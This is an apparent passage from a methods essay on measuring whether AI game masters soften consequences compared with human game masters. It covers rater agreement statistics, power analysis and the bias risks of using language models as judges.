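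Before the main rating, the researchers should convert every reply to plain text, because bold type or bullet points might reveal that a model wrote it. They should also mix human and model replies in a different random order for each rater. A rater who has just read ten deaths may find a broken leg mild, and if the human replies all came last, that change in judgement would look like a difference between human and model replies.

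The researchers can check each rater's consistency by showing about one reply in twenty again several days later. To detect drift, they can also include the same ten reference replies in every session. If a rater's average for these rises from 2.8 in the first session to 3.3 in the last, the rater is judging the same replies to be half a point more severe. The researchers can include session as a factor in the analysis, or have the rater return to the practice replies before continuing.

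After scoring all the replies, the raters see a sample of them again and guess whether a person or a model wrote each one. Asking earlier would encourage them to think about who wrote each reply while they score it.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of identical scores is a poor measure of agreement when some outcomes are rare. Artstein gives the example of two people searching a text of over 19,000 words and symbols for a feature that covers about 200 of them. If they marked completely different sets of 200, they would still agree on 98 per cent of the text. Likewise, if few replies kill the character, two severity raters could agree on nearly every reply without ever agreeing on which ones were fatal.

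Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) shows that alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, which is useful because no rater will read every reply.

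Suppose that one rater gives four replies scores of 4, 1, 0 and 3, and another gives them 4, 2, 0 and 3. They differ by 1 point on one reply, so the average squared difference across the four replies is 0.25. The average squared difference between all possible pairs of the eight scores is 5.39. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/5.39, or about 0.95.

That calculation treats the steps on the scale as equal. If a 1 against a 2 counted as much as a 0 against a 6, and likewise for every other mismatch, alpha would fall to 0.72. Krippendorff also gives an ordinal version of alpha, which uses only the order of the levels. It suits this scale best, because the step from a broken leg to a death is probably larger than the step from a delay to a twisted ankle.

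According to Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, Krippendorff describes an alpha of 0.8 as the customary requirement and 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions. These thresholds are conventions, and alpha also depends on how much the replies vary in severity. If nearly every reply scored 2 or 3, small disagreements would produce a low alpha even among careful raters.

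The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the replies themselves. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* divides the variance into parts for the items, the raters and the remaining error. With assumed variances of 1.5 for replies, 0.3 for raters and 1.2 for error, the ICC for one rater is

1.5 / (1.5 + 0.3 + 1.2) = 0.5

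This version measures absolute agreement, so it counts a generally harsh rater as a source of disagreement. A consistency version leaves out the 0.3 and gives 0.56. As *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains, consistency is enough for ranking items, but absolute agreement matters when the scores themselves matter. If every rater scored every reply, a harsh rater would raise the human and model averages equally and leave *D* unchanged. If each rater scored only some of the replies, a harsh one might receive more of the human replies and make the model look soft. The study should therefore report absolute agreement and give each rater the same proportion of human and model replies.

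### Why four raters can be enough

An ICC of 0.5 sounds poor, but it describes one rater, and averaging several raters cancels much of their random error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters when a single rater has reliability *r*:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5 and four raters, this is (4 × 0.5)/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 2/2.5 = 0.8. The variances above give the same answer. The 1.5 from the replies stays the same, but the other 1.5 shrinks to a quarter, or 0.375, and 1.5/(1.5 + 0.375) = 0.8. Two raters would give 0.67 and eight would give 0.89, so going from four raters to eight brings a smaller improvement than going from two to four.

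The formula also works well on real ratings. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, a review of medical guidelines, the average ICC was 0.73 for a single reviewer. The formula predicts 0.92 for four reviewers, close to the reported 0.91.

Published reliability figures don't always make clear whether they apply to a single rater or to the average of several. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five experts rate the tension in six stories and reported an ICC of 0.92 for the experts' average rating. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that corresponds to about 0.70 for one expert. They also reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, which is surprisingly high because alpha is normally close to the single-rater figure. A severity study should report the single-rater and average figures separately, and base them on far more than six replies.

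### Scenes, game masters and raters in one analysis

If 12 game masters each answer 32 scenes, the study has 384 human replies, but they are not 384 independent pieces of evidence. One unusually harsh person contributes 32 of them, and one unusually deadly scene contributes 12. A mixed model accounts for this by estimating each source of variation separately:

*S* = *a* + *Dh* + *u* + *vh* + *g* + *r* + *e*

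Here *S* is one rater's score for one reply, and *h* is 1 if a person wrote the reply and 0 if the model did. The model's average severity is *a*, and *D* is the average difference in severity between people and the model. The term *u* is how severe replies at a particular decision point tend to be, and *v* is how far the human–model difference at that point is from *D*. The term *g* is the game master's usual harshness and applies only to human replies, *r* is the rater's usual harshness, and *e* is the remaining error.

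Statisticians call the effects of decision points, game masters and raters "random" because the analysis treats those in the study as samples from larger groups. The uncertainty in *D* then reflects how much *D* might change with other decision points, game masters and raters. The tested model isn't a sample from a larger group, but researchers should still run it several times at each decision point to reduce noise.

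Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that ignoring one of these sources leads to too many false positives. They describe a researcher who compares two treatments for depression but ignores differences between therapists in the analysis. If one treatment happened to get better therapists, it would appear to work better. A study of softening could make the same mistake by recruiting a few harsh game masters and treating their habits as typical of people.

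### How many scenes and game masters

The sample size depends on several quantities that nobody has measured for game masters, so the inputs here are assumptions. Suppose the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.5 points, and the difference between the human and model averages has a standard deviation of 1.0 across decision points. The researchers use the usual 5 per cent significance threshold and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 points, which is called the test's power.

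If game masters didn't differ in their usual harshness, the required number of decision points would be

((1.96 + 0.84) × 1.0 / 0.5)² = 31.4

which rounds up to 32. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power.

Now suppose that game masters' usual severity has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With *n* decision points and *m* game masters, the standard error of *D* is

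√(1.0²/*n* + 0.6²/*m*)

For 32 decision points and 12 game masters, the standard error is √(0.031 + 0.030), or about 0.25. A true difference of 0.5 is then about two standard errors, which barely reaches the threshold for significance, and the power falls to about 52 per cent. An analysis that ignored the differences between game masters would also produce a significant result about 16 per cent of the time when the true difference was zero, instead of 5 per cent.

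| Decision points | Game masters | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12 | 52% |
| 32 | 24 | 64% |
| 64 | 12 | 65% |
| 64 | 23 | 81% |
| 540 | 12 | 80% |

Doubling the number of game masters helps about as much as doubling the number of decision points, but increasing both is the only practical way to restore the power. With 12 game masters, the study would need about 540 decision points to reach 80 per cent power. With eight, it could never exceed about 65 per cent, however many decision points it used. Judd and colleagues show that this ceiling is common in experiments where one sample stays fixed. They also use a more exact method, based on the noncentral *t* distribution, which gives slightly lower power than the figures here.

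*Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that adding people increases power more than adding trials does. That is good advice when trials merely repeat a measurement, but it can mislead here because each scene also has its own peculiarities.

This is a problem for a protocol with only 12 basic scenes, because 12 of its 144 decision points concern the same gorge. If all the variation lay between the basic scenes, the study would effectively have 12 decision points, and even 24 game masters would give it only about 36 per cent power.

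The solution is to write more scenes without asking anyone to answer more of them. Judd and colleagues suggest splitting the material among groups of participants when each response takes a lot of effort. Researchers could write six sets of twelve scenes and give each set to four of the 24 game masters. Each person would still answer twelve, but the study would cover 72 basic scenes and have about 84 per cent power under the same assumptions. However, only four people would answer each scene, each in a different version. Their average would be less precise, which would probably push the standard deviation above 1.0, and four replies can't show the full human range at one scene. Including a few scenes that all 24 people answer would help show that range.

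A pilot with real game masters should replace these assumptions with estimates before the main study begins. If the game masters' usual severity varied by 0.9 points instead of 0.6, the 0.6²/*m* term would more than double.

### Comparing the whole distribution

A difference *D* of zero doesn't mean that people and the model run the game in the same way. In this invented example, both average 2.9 over 100 replies to failed rolls:

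| Score | Human replies | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 45 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |

People let the character off completely in 10 replies and inflicted death or permanent injury in 20, while the model did neither. A player would eventually learn that a failed roll with the model always has consequences but never kills or permanently injures the character, which removes much of the risk one would expect from the average severity.

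To see where the groups differ, researchers can compare the share of replies at or above each score. In the example, 75 per cent of human replies score at least 2, against 95 per cent of the model's, and 20 per cent of human replies score at least 5, against none of the model's. The average difference *D* equals the sum of these gaps, human share minus model share, for scores from 1 to 6. Here the gaps are −10, −20, −10, 15, 20 and 5 percentage points, which add up to zero.

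The main test of the distribution should compare the shares of human and model replies that score 5 or 6 in scenes where death is plausible. Including low-stakes scenes, such as a fall into a muddy ditch, would dilute the difference because characters rarely die in them. Standard tests for comparing distributions, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, assume independent replies, but replies from the same game master or to the same scene may be related. To account for this in the margin of error, researchers can instead resample game masters and basic scenes with replacement, keeping each one's replies together, and recalculate the difference thousands of times.

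Measuring rare outcomes requires many replies. If a model killed nobody in 100 independent replies, its true rate of killing could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A sample of that size would be enough to distinguish the model from people who inflict an outcome rated 5 or 6 in 20 per cent of replies, but not from people who do so in 2 per cent.

A group's rulings will also tend to vary more in severity than a single author's. Some human game masters may never kill a character, and a model that never does would resemble them. The researchers should therefore compare the model with individuals as well as with the group. Each person in the protocol rules on only eight failed rolls, so some may appear lenient by chance. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of inflicting death or permanent injury on each failed roll would inflict neither across all eight about 17 per cent of the time.

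### Using models as raters

Human rating is slow. If four models answered each of the 288 decision points five times, they would produce 5,760 replies. If people rated each reply four times, at a minute per rating, the work would take 384 hours. A language model could rate the replies much faster, but it might favour the kind of writing that models produce.

Sui and colleagues' study of EQ-Bench, a creative writing test in which Claude Sonnet 4 scores stories on 22 criteria, gives a reason for concern. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 261 stories from *The New Yorker* an average of 78.6 out of 100. Stories that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had each written in a single attempt averaged between 82.0 and 83.8.

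Sui and colleagues argue that the models' stories were weaker and that the judge failed to detect their lack of tension. To measure tension, they gave another model each story up to a given sentence and had it predict the ending 100 times. Predictions made in the last fifth of a story were wrong 61 per cent of the time for the magazine's stories and 22 per cent for stories by ten leading models. The magazine's writers weren't working from the test's prompts, so the two sets of stories aren't matched, and predictability is only one part of quality. Still, a judge that rates polished model prose above professionally edited fiction shouldn't be the only rater in a comparison of people and models.

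Sui and colleagues also say that model judges tend to reward urgent language and explicit emotion. If they do the same when rating severity, a model judge would score the catch at the ledge too high because of its jagged rocks and desperate heave, which would hide some of the softening. Giving the judge the plain lists would reduce this risk.

Model judges may do better with concrete questions. In another part of the study, a small model judged whether 600 predicted endings matched the real ones. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 68.3 per cent of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 70.5 per cent. The similar rates are encouraging, but a majority is usually easier to match than one person, and the human agreement was only moderate. A severity judge could answer questions such as "Did the character lose any equipment?" before choosing a score.

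The judge also shouldn't see the human game masters' scores. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, had three models rate, from 0 to 5, how much intention descriptions of animated triangles attributed to the shapes. An early version of the judges' instructions included an expected range based on human averages. The average rating for scenes in which one triangle tricked or coaxed another was 2.46 with that range and 2.31 without it. The effect was small and didn't change the study's conclusions, but it moved the ratings towards the human average of 4.3. In a study of softening, telling a judge that people average 3 at the gorge could pull the model's scores towards 3 and make *D* too small.

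Zhang and colleagues hid the names of the tested models from the judges and used judges from three developers. When they removed the ratings in which a judge scored a model from its own family, the median scores didn't change. Those medians were whole numbers, so a small bias could have left them unchanged. A more serious weakness is that people had rated the human-written descriptions in earlier research, while models rated the model-written ones. A severity study needs the same raters for both groups, or a difference between the raters will look like a difference between the game masters.

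Before using a judge, researchers can test it on replies whose relative severity they already know. Drake and Dong (2025), in *Real-Time World Crafting*, ran a similar test for a game in which a model turns players' descriptions of spells and materials into code. They wrote 40 good scripts and 40 flawed ones and confirmed that their judge, GPT-4.1, scored the good ones higher. They then compared its scores with a second model's. The ICCs were between 0.56 and 0.77 on most criteria, but only 0.24 for how well the code for materials followed the game's logical rules. A judge that is reliable for one quality may therefore be unreliable for another, so realised and threatened harm need separate checks. To test severity ratings, researchers could take a reply in which a character breaks a leg, change only the injury to a sprain or a death, and check whether the judge rates the sprain as less severe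 and the death as more severe.

People should still rate a random sample of human and model replies. If the judge model's errors raise every score by half a point, they cancel out of *D*. Errors that affect the two groups differently will bias *D*, but the sample can be used to correct them. Suppose that the judge's ratings give a *D* of 0.40 across all the replies. In the sample, the judge's ratings give 0.45 and the human ratings give 0.75, so the judge has understated the difference by 0.30. The corrected estimate is 0.40 + 0.30, or 0.70. Its margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on how many replies people rated. If the judge and the human raters often disagree about individual replies, the correction will be so imprecise that the judge's ratings add little to the human ones.
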